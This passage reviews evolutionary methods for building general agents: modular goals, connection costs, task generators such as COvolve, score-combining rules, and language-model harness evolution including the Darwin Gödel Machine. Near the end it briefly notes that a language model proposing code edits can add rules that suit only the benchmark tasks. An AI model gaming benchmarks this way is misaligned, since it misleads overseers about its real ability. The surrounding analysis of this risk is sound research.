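These results show only that the populations could return quickly to past goals. Parter and colleagues also tested them on unseen goals, first by recombining familiar parts. A population that had evolved on the three goals above might be given (*x* EQ *y*) OR (*w* EQ *z*), for example. They then tried goals with one new part, such as AND in place of an XOR. They also made the two kinds of population compete on each new goal, starting with equal numbers of each. Descendants of the populations with changing goals took over in about 75% of runs with new combinations and about 70% of runs with a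 new part. Their advantage was larger on goals that were harder to solve from scratch.

The advantage disappeared on randomly chosen functions outside the family. Both kinds of population adapted at about the same speed and were equally likely to take over. In some other tests, the populations with a history of changing goals adapted more slowly than the others.

A second model gave weaker results. Its genome was a sequence of RNA, a molecule that folds into loops and stems, and the goal was a particular folded shape. Populations that evolved under changing goals again adapted faster to new combinations of familiar shapes, winning about 68% of competitions, but they had no significant advantage when one part of the goal was new. Parter and colleagues suggest the results were weaker because every RNA molecule that reaches one of these goals has separate parts, as the goal itself does. A logic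 circuit can compute the right function even if its wiring isn't divided into separate parts, so past goals have more influence on how the circuit is organised.

The effects of mutations in the circuits fit this account. Compared with mutations in fixed-goal circuits, mutations in circuits evolved with changing goals had a slightly larger effect on the part where they occurred and about a quarter of the effect on other parts. Populations with changing goals had less genetic variety than the others, so greater variety was not the cause.

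This kind of preparation benefits a lineage only through further evolution. A circuit given a new goal still fails at first, and mutation and selection have to repair it. A history of related goals is therefore useful for evolving an agent again for later tasks, but it does not produce a single agent that can perform all of them.

### Why a shared solution speeds up the search

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explained these results with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They replaced the circuit with a table of weights, *A*, that turns a list of inputs *v* into a list of outputs *Av*. If *u* is the list of correct outputs, the fitness, up to a constant, is

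*F* = −‖*Av* − *u*‖² − ε Σ *a*ᵢⱼ²

The first term penalises wrong outputs. The second penalises large weights, but only slightly, because ε is small.

Suppose a system with two inputs and two outputs must turn (1, 1) into (1, 1) under goal 1, and (1, −1) into (1, −1) under goal 2. If *a* and *b* are the weights from the two inputs to the first output, goal 1 requires *a* + *b* = 1 and goal 2 requires *a* − *b* = 1. Under goal 1 alone, the best solution is close to *a* = *b* = 0.5, the smallest weights that satisfy the equation. This solution is not modular, because the first output depends on both inputs. Both equations hold only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which makes the first output depend only on the first input.

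Suppose evolution always moves the weights in the direction that raises fitness fastest, starting from (0, 0.6). Under goal 1, the weights move to the nearest point on the first line, (0.2, 0.8). If the goal then stays the same, only the small penalty on weights moves them along the line towards (0.5, 0.5). With ε = 0.01, this stage is about 200 times slower than the approach to the line. If the goal instead changes to goal 2, the weights move straight from (0.2, 0.8) to (1, 0). That point solves both goals, so the weights stay there when the goal changes again, apart from the tiny effect of the penalty.

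The same example shows why the result can carry over to unseen goals. After evolution with both goals, the full table of weights copies each input to the matching output. A new goal of the same kind, such as turning (3, 1) into (3, 1), needs no change to the weights. The weights that evolved under goal 1 alone are all 0.5 and turn (3, 1) into (2, 2) instead.

Unrelated goals usually have no solution in common. In networks with three or more inputs, the lines of solutions for two randomly chosen goals almost never meet. Switching between the goals keeps the weights near the point where the lines are closest, where they solve neither goal well. Kashtan and colleagues call this evolutionary confusion. Some pairs of goals share a solution even though they don't divide into the same parts, and switching between them speeds up evolution but produces no modules. The speedup therefore depends on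 the goals having a common solution, and building them from the same parts is one way to ensure that.

The model does not fully match the logic circuits. In the model, evolution toward a fixed goal quickly produces correct outputs, and the slow stage only reduces the weights. In the circuit simulations, researchers measured the time to the first perfect circuit, so the delay came before the problem was solved. Kashtan and colleagues compare movement along the line to movement across a plateau, a region where most mutations leave the score unchanged. Their model has no separate peaks on which evolution could get stuck, and they expect changing goals to help even more where such peaks exist. In the circuit simulations, the speed-up from changing goals grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal. If one goal took ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up was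 about five times as large.

In the model, changing goals are also related to Chalmers's method. When the two goals alternate very quickly, evolution behaves as if fitness were their average, so scoring every candidate on both goals in every generation would lead to the same weights. Alternating the goals takes less computation per generation because each candidate is scored on only one.

### Where changing goals stop helping

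The benefit depends on how often the goal changes. If it changes too rarely, evolution settles on a specialised solution before each change, as it would with a fixed goal. If it changes too often, genomes cannot accumulate information about it. Parter and colleagues report that rates spanning several orders of magnitude worked in their two models. However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) reviews later work in which modules appeared only at certain rates of change and failed to appear in some types of network.

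The benefit also fades once the goals stop changing. Parter and colleagues took populations that adapted easily and kept them on their last goal, with a small penalty for circuits of more than ten gates. Within a few tens of generations, the populations had lost much of their ability to produce useful variations. A modular circuit tends to need extra gates, so selection under a fixed goal favours more compact and entangled designs. Someone who wants to keep an evolved population adaptable has to keep varying its tasks and accept that its members may be somewhat less efficient at the current one.

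For most practical tasks, the greater difficulty is finding suitable goals. Parter and colleagues could write down *f*, *g* and *h* because they had invented the problem. Nobody has broken driving or housework down into parts that recombine as cleanly. Ellefsen and colleagues say it is unclear how to design such training problems for neural networks.

### Modules from a cost on connections

Modular networks can evolve without any change of goal. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes an experiment by Clune, Mouret and Lipson in which networks had to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. A network can solve the problem by checking the left and right halves separately and combining the answers. Selection for accuracy alone produced networks without separate modules. Adding selection for few connections produced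 modular networks, which adapted faster to new environments.

This method is easier to apply than modularly varying goals because a program can count the connections in any network. The experimenter doesn't need to know how the task divides into parts, although the retina task does divide neatly. But the experimenter does have to decide how to weigh the number of connections against performance, and the same problem arises when combining scores.

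Ellefsen and colleagues tested whether such modules would help an agent that learns during its lifetime. Their simulated animal meets four kinds of food in summer and four others in winter. In each season two of the four are poisonous, and the animal has to find out which by eating them. A season lasts five days and a lifetime three years, so each set of foods returns twice. An animal that still remembers the summer foods after a winter can avoid the poisonous ones without trying them again.

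The program assigned the poisons at random for each lifetime, so a genome could not encode them in advance. It scored each network over four lifetimes per generation. Each network's ten inputs signalled the food present, reward and punishment. Some of its neurons could turn learning up or down in the connections of others, a mechanism called neuromodulation. Ellefsen and colleagues ran evolution 100 times with a penalty on connections and 100 times without one, for 20,000 generations each. They then tested the best network from every run in 80 new lifetimes.

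| Median or share of runs | Performance only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score (0.5 for eating everything or nothing) | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Score when the program erased learning after each season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Reward inputs in a separate module | 4% | 31% |

The second row is the most informative about forgetting, because in those runs the program reset the learned weights to random values at the end of every season, so no network could retain anything. The connection cost no longer gave an advantage, which suggests that the advantage had come from remembering and not from faster learning in general. Networks without the cost did better when the program erased their memories, apparently because what they had learned in one season interfered with the next.

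In a separate test, the better networks from each group learned the winter foods for 50 days and then encountered the summer foods. Those that had evolved with a connection cost remembered more of the winter foods and also learned the summer foods better. Neuromodulation was essential, since median scores without it were only 0.72 with a connection cost and 0.70 with no connection cost.

Modularity may not be the whole cause. The networks with a connection cost were much sparser, and performance correlated with both sparsity and modularity. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that having few connections may by itself reduce forgetting. They also gave summer and winter foods separate inputs, which makes the two skills easier to keep apart. They did not test skills that share the same sensors, as they do in many tasks.

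The 80 test lifetimes did not contain new kinds of task either. There are six ways to choose two poisonous foods out of four, so there are only 36 combinations for the two seasons, and all of them almost certainly occurred during the 20,000 generations of evolution. The random assignments forced the networks to learn within each lifetime, but the test does not show that they could learn anything besides which of these foods to eat.

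### Generating tasks automatically

Designing tasks by hand limits how many a researcher can use. Coleman, Blair and Clune (2014), in *Automated Generation of Environments to Test the General Learning Capabilities*, noted that studies of evolved networks that learn usually relied on one or two environments. They wrote a program to generate more. Each environment has a set of states and actions, and the program randomly chooses which action leads from which state to which other state, and which of these moves earn a reward. A researcher can vary the difficulty, for example by adding actions or giving the agent more steps in each trial.

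Coleman and colleagues used HyperNEAT to evolve three kinds of network: one with fixed weights, one with weights that changed during its lifetime, and one that could also switch this learning on and off. Each run began by generating a set of environments, eight by default. An agent was tested in them one after another, and the program reset its network before each new environment. The number of trials in each environment equalled the number of environments in the set, and only the agent's reward in the last trial counted.

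The results depended heavily on which kind of difficulty increased. The two learning networks performed about equally as trials became longer. The simpler one did significantly better with eight or more actions, while the one that could switch its learning on and off did significantly better with 16 environments. A study that varied only one of these settings could have found either network better. Lengthening trials beyond four steps made little difference, whereas raising the number of environments above four greatly reduced the scores of all three networks. But in Chalmers's experiment, adding tasks barely lowered the score on the selected ones. His tasks shared a single compact solution, the delta rule, while randomly generated environments may have much less in common for an agent to use.

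Coleman and colleagues scored the final networks on the same environments that had guided their evolution, so the scores do not measure performance on unseen ones. They also point out that an agent can store one fixed behaviour for each environment and try them in turn until one works. The number of trials is just enough for this. With eight environments, such an agent would need eight stored behaviours, none of which would have to work in a ninth. The obvious control would be to generate more environments with the same settings and use them only for testing, which would take almost no extra work once the generator exists.

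A generator can also respond to what the agents can already do. In POET, a 2019 system by Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley, environments and the policies that solve them develop together. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *COvolve* that POET trains a separate policy for each environment. This produces a collection of specialists, so someone has to choose which one to run in an unseen environment.

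COvolve tries to turn such a collection into a single way of acting. The language model GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs, and each round has four steps:

1. The language model rewrites the current policy in several ways, and COvolve keeps the version that does best in the newest environment.
2. COvolve runs every policy so far in every environment so far and records the success rates.
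3. It calculates how often to use each policy so that the lowest expected success rate in any environment is as high as possible. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium of a game between policies and environments.
4. The language model writes several variations of the newest environment, and COvolve keeps the one in which the mixture does worst.

For example, suppose an old policy succeeds every time in environment A but only 20% of the time in environment B, while a new one succeeds 40% of the time in A and 80% in B. Using only the new policy gives a worst result of 40%. The best mixture uses the old policy a third of the time and succeeds 60% of the time in both environments. COvolve picks a policy at random before each episode, without looking at the environment. This protects old skills but may not produce a single policy that has all of them.

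Sygkounas and colleagues tried the method on mazes with locked doors (MiniGrid), navigation among obstacles, and driving in the CARLA simulator. The latest policy often did worse on earlier generated environments, and the mixture limited this loss. The language model failed in all three domains when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment without going through the easier ones first.

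They then tested the policies in three standard MiniGrid environments and a CARLA town not used in selection. The table shows average success over two runs of the whole process.

| Unseen environment | Latest policy | Equal mixture of all policies | COvolve mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six connected rooms (MiniGrid) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Key and door (MiniGrid) | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Locked room (MiniGrid) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
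| Second town (CARLA) | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The policies evidently did not depend on the exact layout of the mazes in which COvolve had selected them. But the MiniGrid tests, with at most one key and one locked door, were considerably easier than the generated mazes, which often required several keys in sequence. The latest policy also had a perfect score on all three tests, so they give no reason to prefer the mixture. Only the driving test separates the two, and a difference of 0.09 between averages of two runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09, is weak evidence. GPT-5.2, which wrote the policies, may also have encountered code for these public benchmarks during training, even though the selection process had not used them.

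The method still depends on people to define a valid task. Without restrictions, the language model can generate unsolvable environments, and an adversary that selects for the lowest success rate would favour them. Sygkounas and colleagues prevented this by writing helper functions for each domain that guarantee a solution exists. These functions also limit how far the generated tasks can depart from what their designers intended.

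The two runs generated different sets of environments, so a harder test would be to try each run's policies in the other run's environments. These tasks would be new to the policies but about as difficult as those COvolve used to select them.

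## Combining many scores into one fitness

When each candidate is tested on ten tasks, the program that chooses parents has to compare candidates with ten scores each. This is easy if one candidate is best at every task. Usually each is better at some tasks, so the choice depends on how the scores are combined. Chalmers averaged each learning rule's scores over all its tasks, while COvolve chose its mixture of policies by the lowest success rate in any environment. These methods can favour very different agents, even when the tasks and candidates are the same.

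Suppose three candidates have taken three tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A is perfect on two tasks and nearly useless on the third. B is mediocre on all three. C is good at task 1 and about as good as B on the other two.

### Six rules and three candidates

The simplest rule is to add or average the scores, and both give the same ranking. A wins with a mean of 0.70, ahead of C with 0.67 and B with 0.60. A gain on any task offsets an equal loss on any other, so selecting on the mean tends to produce agents that excel at tasks where progress is easy and neglect those where it is hard.

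A normalised sum divides each score by a reference value for its task before adding. The reference might be a specialist's best score or the best score in the group. Here the best scores in the group are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6. Dividing by these gives A a total of 2.17, B 2.20 and C 2.33, so C wins. If the experimenter had instead divided by the best specialist's scores, and those were 1.0 on every task, A would still have won.

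C also wins if the program multiplies the scores. The products are 0.1 for A, 0.216 for B and 0.27 for C. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, so the same improvement raises the product most on the agent's weakest task. An extra 0.1 raises C's product by 20% on task 3, but by only 11% on task 1. A product favours balanced agents, and an agent that scores zero on any task has a fitness of zero, however well it does on the others.

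The minimum counts only an agent's worst score, so B wins with 0.6. Selecting on the minimum favors agents without a serious weakness, but improving on other tasks doesn't raise an agent's fitness. If a mutation raised B's scores on tasks 1 and 2 to 1.0, B's fitness would still be 0.6.

Pareto ranking compares candidates task by task instead of combining their scores. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. In the example, all three candidates rank equally because none dominates another. C beats B on task 1, ties with it on task 2 and loses on task 3, while A beats both B and C on two tasks but loses to them on task 3. Keeping every non-dominated candidate preserves a range of trade-offs in the population, from extreme specialists to all-rounders.

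Pareto ranking gives less guidance as the number of tasks grows. Suppose 100 candidates have unrelated scores on *m* tasks. The chance that one candidate dominates another by beating it on every task is 1/2ᵐ. With three tasks, an average of about 12 others dominate each candidate. With ten tasks, that average falls to about 0.1, so at least 90% of the population ties for the top rank.

Lexicase selection chooses each parent by filtering the candidates one task at a time, using a new random task order for each parent. It keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first task, then the best of those on the next task, and so on. If several remain at the end, it picks one at random. A is the best on tasks 1 and 2, and B is the best on task 3, so A becomes a parent two times in three and B one in three. C is never chosen, because it isn't outright best on any task. Lexicase produces a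 population of specialists and can eliminate an agent that is second best on every task.

Scores with many decimal places rarely tie, so the first task in the order usually decides which candidate is selected. A variant called epsilon-lexicase keeps every candidate whose score is close to the best. If "close" means within 0.1, C survives task 1 alongside A and task 3 alongside B. C never reproduced without this tolerance, but it now wins three of the six possible task orders and so supplies half the parents. A wins the other three orders and B wins none.

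The search method limits the choice of rule. An evolution strategy needs a number for every perturbation, or at least a complete ranking of them. Means, products and minimums provide these numbers, but lexicase selection provides only a list of parents, which suits a genetic algorithm.

### Scores in different units

Now suppose the experimenter records task 3 on a scale of 0 to 10. A's score on it becomes 1, B's becomes 6 and C's becomes 5, although their performance has not changed.

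| Rule | Winner with task 3 out of 1 | Winner with task 3 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean | A | B |
| Sum after dividing by the best in the group | C | C |
| Product | C | C |
| Minimum | B | A |
| Pareto ranking | None | None |
| Lexicase, no tolerance | A two times in three, otherwise B | A two times in three, otherwise B |

A change of units alters the winner under the sum and the minimum, because both compare numbers from different tasks directly. It doesn't alter the winner under the product, but moving the zero point can. If the experimenter adds 10 to every score in the original table, the products become 1,222 for A, 1,191 for B and 1,213 for C, and A wins. Neither change affects Pareto ranking or lexicase without a tolerance, since they only compare candidates on the same task.

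Normalising the scores before adding them removes the arbitrary units, but someone must still choose the reference values. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, found that this choice determined which robot won. They used CMA-ES to evolve the bodies of simulated robot manipulators, each with up to five jointed appendages around a central root. They evolved the generalist for five tasks: rotating an object, flipping a cube, picking objects up, holding a hammer while an arm swings it, and hanging from a bar. Reinforcement learning trained a separate controller for each body on each task, so only the generalist's body is shared across the five tasks.

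Some of these task scores already combined more than one measure. The score for hanging, for example, was the number of seconds a robot stayed on the bar, with each second weighted less (down to half) the more torque the joints used. Guo and colleagues divided each task score by the best specialist's score at the start of the run and added the five results to get one fitness. They ran evolution once, for 70 generations.

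The same body stayed in the lead from about generation 11 to generation 55. It was good at flipping and hanging, but it rotated objects slowly and could neither pick them up nor hold the hammer. In generation 56, a very similar body appeared, with one link fewer in its long appendage and one more in a shorter one. It had some success at all five tasks, and the sum rose sharply. The body with the highest sum of the run appeared in generation 60. It was better at flipping and picking, but it rotated objects more slowly, and its sum was higher even though it dropped the hammer in almost every episode.

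Guo and colleagues then divided each task score by the best score on that task within this run, instead of by the specialist's score. The body from generation 56 now came first, and they chose it as their generalist. The new divisor gives extra weight to tasks on which every body in the run fell short of the specialist. If the run's best score on a task was half the specialist's, the weight of that task doubles. They rescored the bodies after evolution had finished, so the change affected which body they chose but not which bodies evolved.

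The chosen body flipped the cube more often than the flipping specialist and hung from the bar for nearly as long as the hanging specialist. It rotated objects at a quarter of the specialist's rate and dropped the hammer in one episode in five, compared with one in thirty. The main text describes it as almost as good as the specialist at picking. According to the appendix, it lifted almost every object, but when a force pulled on the object, it held on for only a quarter of the test, while the specialist held on for nearly all of it. With only one run, we can't tell how often choosing a body by a normalised sum sacrifices an ability in this way.

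### One task can dominate a mean

Putting all the scores on the same scale does not give the tasks equal influence. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) used a genetic algorithm to evolve optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes during training. Each genome combined up to four standard update terms with settings such as the learning rate. Its fitness was a mean over six runs, two random seeds on each of three image-recognition tasks. Each run's score was mostly the trained network's accuracy.

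The best evolved optimizer scored 0.895 overall, compared with 0.872 for Adam, a widely used standard optimizer. It improved on Adam by 0.003 on handwritten digits, 0.014 on pictures of clothing and 0.050 on small colour photographs, so about three quarters of the gain came from the photographs. Adam was already close to perfect on the digits, so that task could hardly affect which of the better genomes won.

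Failed runs had far more influence. If a network's training error grew out of control, the run scored −1. One such failure on the photographs would lower the mean of the six runs by about 0.27, roughly twelve times the evolved optimizer's lead over Adam. Although the formula was a plain mean, this penalty made reliable training almost a requirement.

Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of luck on each task score, while averaging over tasks lets success on one task make up for failure on another. An experimenter who wants balanced agents could keep the average over seeds but multiply the three task scores instead of averaging them. Marfinetz reports a single evolutionary run, and the fitness included accuracy on the test images of the same three tasks, so the result is weak evidence that the optimizer would do well elsewhere.

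### Products and zero scores

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would probably have changed the course of the robot run. Until generation 55, the leading body could not pick up objects or hold the hammer, so its product would have been at or close to zero however well it flipped the cube. If every candidate in a population has a fitness of zero, selection has no basis for favoring any of them, as happened with the Atari game Pitfall. With the sum, flipping and hanging could improve while the other abilities were still missing. Once a body with all five abilities existed, however, a product would probably have ranked it above the later one that kept dropping the hammer.

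An experimenter can avoid zeros by giving partial credit within a task. Guo and colleagues did this for a sixth task, in which a specialist had to pull a cube out of a narrow pipe. Most bodies could not move the cube. The program scored bodies that could not touch it by how close they came, those that touched it by how far behind it they could reach, and those that hooked it by how far they dragged it. Only bodies that could drag the cube went on to training, and these ranked above all others.

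In *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) evolved one network for five two-input logic tasks (XOR, AND, OR, NAND and NOR). A CPPN generated the network, and a fixed signal for each task set the neurons' sensitivity and shifted their thresholds. Fitness throughout was the product of the accuracies on the tasks, and a run succeeded if the network reached at least 98% accuracy on every task. With the common tanh activation function, 100% of runs succeeded on one task, 68% on two, 34% on three and none on all five.

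Most of the failures came from XOR. The networks solved AND, OR, NAND and NOR but stopped at exactly 75% on XOR, getting three of its four input patterns right. In a repeat of the experiment, every combination of tasks without XOR succeeded, while XOR failed whenever AND or NAND was also present. Running evolution ten times longer did not help. In XOR, the output has to rise when one input is on and fall again when both are. The tanh function only rises, so several neurons have to combine to produce the fall. When Claret and colleagues used a sine function for XOR and tanh for the other tasks, all 30 runs solved all five tasks, typically within 14 generations.

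Gradient descent found a solution with tanh alone in every run on a network of the same kind, so such solutions exist. Evolution with a directly encoded network also succeeded in 77% of runs. The fall from 100% to 0% therefore reflects this combination of tasks, network and search, and does not show that five tasks are too many for evolution.

Claret and colleagues did not compare the product with any other rule, so their experiment cannot show how much the product contributed. A small calculation suggests that a mean would have met the same obstacle. A network that scores 75% on XOR and 100% on every other task has a product of 0.75 and a mean of 0.95. Suppose a mutation solves XOR but gets one of the four AND patterns wrong. In their main design, NAND is AND with the output inverted, so the network also makes a mistake on NAND. The product falls to 0.56 and the mean to 0.90, so both rules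 reject the mutant. Under the minimum, it would tie with its parent. Under lexicase, it would reproduce whenever XOR came first in the order and no other candidate had solved XOR. Including AND and NAND as separate tasks also counts the same ability twice, which unintentionally gives it extra weight.

### Lexicase selection on five obstacles

*Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* directly tests lexicase. The simulated HalfCheetah robot faced five obstacles: a wall to climb, a low tunnel, a maze it could leave only by going backwards, a jump, and stairs with holes. The obstacles have little in common. Agents that evolved on one obstacle scored 0.12 or less on any other, where 1 is the score of agents that evolved on that other obstacle.

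The study tested two kinds of agent. The simpler kind has one small program for each of the robot's six joints. The other is a tangled program graph, whose teams pass control to one of several sets of six such programs. For each kind, the researchers compared epsilon-lexicase with tournament selection, which divides the population into small groups and lets the agent with the best overall score in each group reproduce. They ran each of the four combinations ten times.

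Lexicase produced better specialists for both kinds of agent. On the stairs, the best member of the graph population scored 0.99 on average with lexicase and 0.63 with tournament selection. But a population can contain a specialist for each obstacle without containing a generalist. When a single agent had to face all the obstacles, the simpler agents benefited much less from lexicase. The graph agents with lexicase did significantly better than the other three combinations for every number of obstacles from two to five.

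The way these graphs evolve may explain the difference. Two thirds of the graph population is simple agents, and a mutation can plug one of them into a graph as a new branch. Lexicase keeps a good wall climber in the population even if it can do nothing else, so a graph can later add it as a branch. A population of ordinary neural networks has no such mechanism, so lexicase might well produce specialists that never combine.

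Even the best agent performed unevenly, scoring 0.95 on the tunnel, 0.77 on the stairs and 0.74 on the wall, but 0.32 on the maze and 0.16 on the jump. This profile is closer to candidate A's than to B's. The agent used the same set of programs for the jump and the stairs, which may be why it did so badly on the jump. The agents also received a number identifying each obstacle, and the best agent relied heavily on it to choose a branch. The study shows that an agent can store several behaviours and retrieve the right one when it is told which task it faces.

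### Selecting on one game at a time

Lexicase needs every agent's score on every task, which took 15 episodes per agent in each generation of the obstacle study. Kelly and Heywood (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning in Atari Video Games with Emergent Tangled Program Graphs*, instead based fitness on one task at a time. Every ten generations, their program chose one of three Atari games at random, and an agent's fitness was its average score in that game until the next choice. In each generation, the program deleted the worst half of the agents and replaced them with mutated copies of survivors.

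An agent lasts under this scheme only if it avoids deletion while other games are in play. Unlike in lexicase, it does not have to be the best at any game. If the program deleted the worst of the three example candidates, C would survive task 1 and task 3 and would tie for last place with B on task 2. Kelly and Heywood also protected the best agent for each game from deletion, so that the population could not completely lose the ability to play one game while selection concentrated on another.

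They ran this five times on each of two groups of games. After evolution they looked for the best generalist by testing the agents on all three games, discarding any that another agent dominated, and choosing the one with the largest product of scores. The product avoids a problem of units. One of the resulting generalists scored 23,700 in Battle Zone and 1,431 in Asteroids, so in a plain sum a 10% improvement in Battle Zone would outweigh everything the agent could do in Asteroids. (With positive scores the product makes the Pareto step unnecessary, since an agent that dominates another always has the larger product.)

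For each game, the table compares each generalist with the best agent at that game from any of the same runs, with agents evolved on that game alone in an earlier study, and with DQN, which trained on each game separately.

| Game | Generalist | Best for this game in the same runs | Evolved on this game alone | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 14,683 | 30,689 | 35,264 | 8,309 |
| Frostbite | 3,092 | 3,836 | 5,358 | 328 |
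| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,988 | 4,127 | 7,920 | 2,311 |
| Asteroids | 1,431 | 2,389 | 2,673 | 1,629 |
| Battle Zone | 23,700 | 40,933 | 40,033 | 26,300 |
| Zaxxon | 4,364 | 4,484 | 6,050 | 4,977 |

The generalist for the first three games beat DQN on all of them, and the generalist for the other three did not differ significantly from DQN. The generalists reached between 42% and 72% of the scores of specialists, which had evolved on one game alone. Part of this gap may have arisen because the generalists had less experience of each game, which was in play for only about a third of the generations in the mixed runs. The specialists could not play the other games in their group usefully well, so switching games was necessary to evolve generalists.

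Matching DQN is also harder in some games than in others. Kelly and Heywood plotted their results on a scale from random play (0%) to DQN (100%). In Centipede, one first-generation agent pressed the same joystick direction and fire button in every frame and scored 12,890, well above 100% on this scale and above a professional human tester's 11,963. If these percentages had served as fitness, reaching 100% would have been trivial in Centipede but difficult in Zaxxon.

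The Atari agents received no label for the game being played, but the screens of different games look nothing alike. In the generalist for the first group, seven teams of programs helped to play both Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. Apart from the team at the root of the graph, which takes part in every decision, the rest worked on a single game. Kelly, Voegerl and colleagues later removed these visual cues in *Evolving Hierarchical Memory-Prediction Machines in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where agents handled six control tasks without a label and had to infer the current task from how their inputs changed. This is a harder kind of generality than the obstacle study required.

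### Every computable task at once

All these experiments leave people to choose the tasks and their weights. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that includes every task a computer could present. They defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

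This is the limiting case of a weighted sum, and it allows the same trade-offs as any other sum. An agent can fail a complicated environment completely and lose almost nothing. An experimenter could use at most a rough approximation of this measure as fitness, because no program can calculate *K*(μ) for every environment and nobody can run an agent in infinitely many of them.

A more basic objection is that the length of a task's shortest program, and so the task's weight, depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the program. Suppose chess takes 30 bits on one machine and a simple maze takes 10. The maze then counts about a million times as much as chess. On another machine, with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 10 bits and the maze 30, which reverses the ratio. Two agents, one good at chess and the other at mazes, could swap ranks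 without any change in what they do.

Choosing a reference machine is another way of choosing the weights. The choice can change program lengths by only a limited amount, because any such machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. But the weights depend exponentially on program length, so even a short translation program of 20 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million. In the worked example, a factor of ten on one task was enough to change the winner.

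Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality more modestly, as the expected score on a task drawn from some stated distribution. They argue that this average is not enough to compare models, because a model that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. They recommend plotting success against difficulty and examining the shape of the curve. Their measure of generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread of an agent's successes along the difficulty scale. It is large when the agent succeeds on the easier tasks and consistently fails above some difficulty.

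The curve is useful for inspecting an agent, but 1/*S* alone would make a poor fitness. By Dhar and colleagues' formula, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has a generality of 3.46. One that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has a generality of only 1.22, although it can do everything the first can and more. Selecting on generality alone would favour agents that solve only the easiest tasks. An experimenter would have to combine it with a measure of how much the agent can do, and again decide how much of one to give up for the other.

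## Evolving the program around a language model

Evolution can also improve a language-model agent without changing the model's weights. A language model only produces text, so a program called the harness has to turn that text into actions. The harness sends the model its prompts, runs the commands in the model's output, returns the results, controls how much of a long conversation to keep, and ends the run. In harness evolution, the genome is the harness's code, and fitness is usually the share of benchmark tasks that the model solves with that harness.

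A small random change to a weight in a neural network usually leaves the network working, but a random change to a line of code often breaks the program, so a language model writes the mutations. It reads the current code and the records of past runs, looks for the cause of a failure, and proposes an edit.

In the charger example, candidate E drove a metre past the charger when it started 2 metres away. A random mutation might change either of E's two numbers in either direction. A language model could identify from the log that *b* kept the robot moving, and set *b* to zero. That edit raises the score from 9 to 9.5 when the robot starts 2 metres away, but lowers it from 9.5 to 8 when the robot starts 8 metres away, which the log of the short trial would not show. Because a well-reasoned edit can still make the agent worse at other tasks, a language model's mutations need testing as much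 as random ones do.

A search can use far fewer candidates when a language model proposes the edits. The best-known system of this kind tests 80 new agents in a whole run, whereas the genetic algorithm for Atari games tested 1,000 in every generation. But the model has access to the tasks as well as the scores, so it can add rules to the code that suit only those tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

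A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with benchmark tests and kept the resulting agents in an archive. The first agent had a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each of the 80 iterations then produced one new agent:

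1. The program picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. In a simplified version of this rule, the weight is the score divided by one more than the number of offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 30% and has none gets 30. Even the worst agent in the archive keeps some chance.
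2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is the new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent in stages, to avoid spending money on bad ones. On SWE-bench, where agents fix real problems in Python software, it starts with 10 tasks. An agent that can still edit code gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the best two in the archive, it gets another 140.
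5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

All of this ran in isolated environments with time limits. The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. If the best agent again solved 19 of the 50 search tasks in the full run, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%, up from about 14% for the first agent. That is a gain of roughly 15 points on unseen exercises, compared with 24 on those used to select agents. The SWE-bench score doesn't allow a similar estimate, because it comes from the tasks used to rank the agents.

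The changes were ordinary engineering. The best SWE-bench agent could view part of a file instead of the whole file, and replace a single passage of text. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them.

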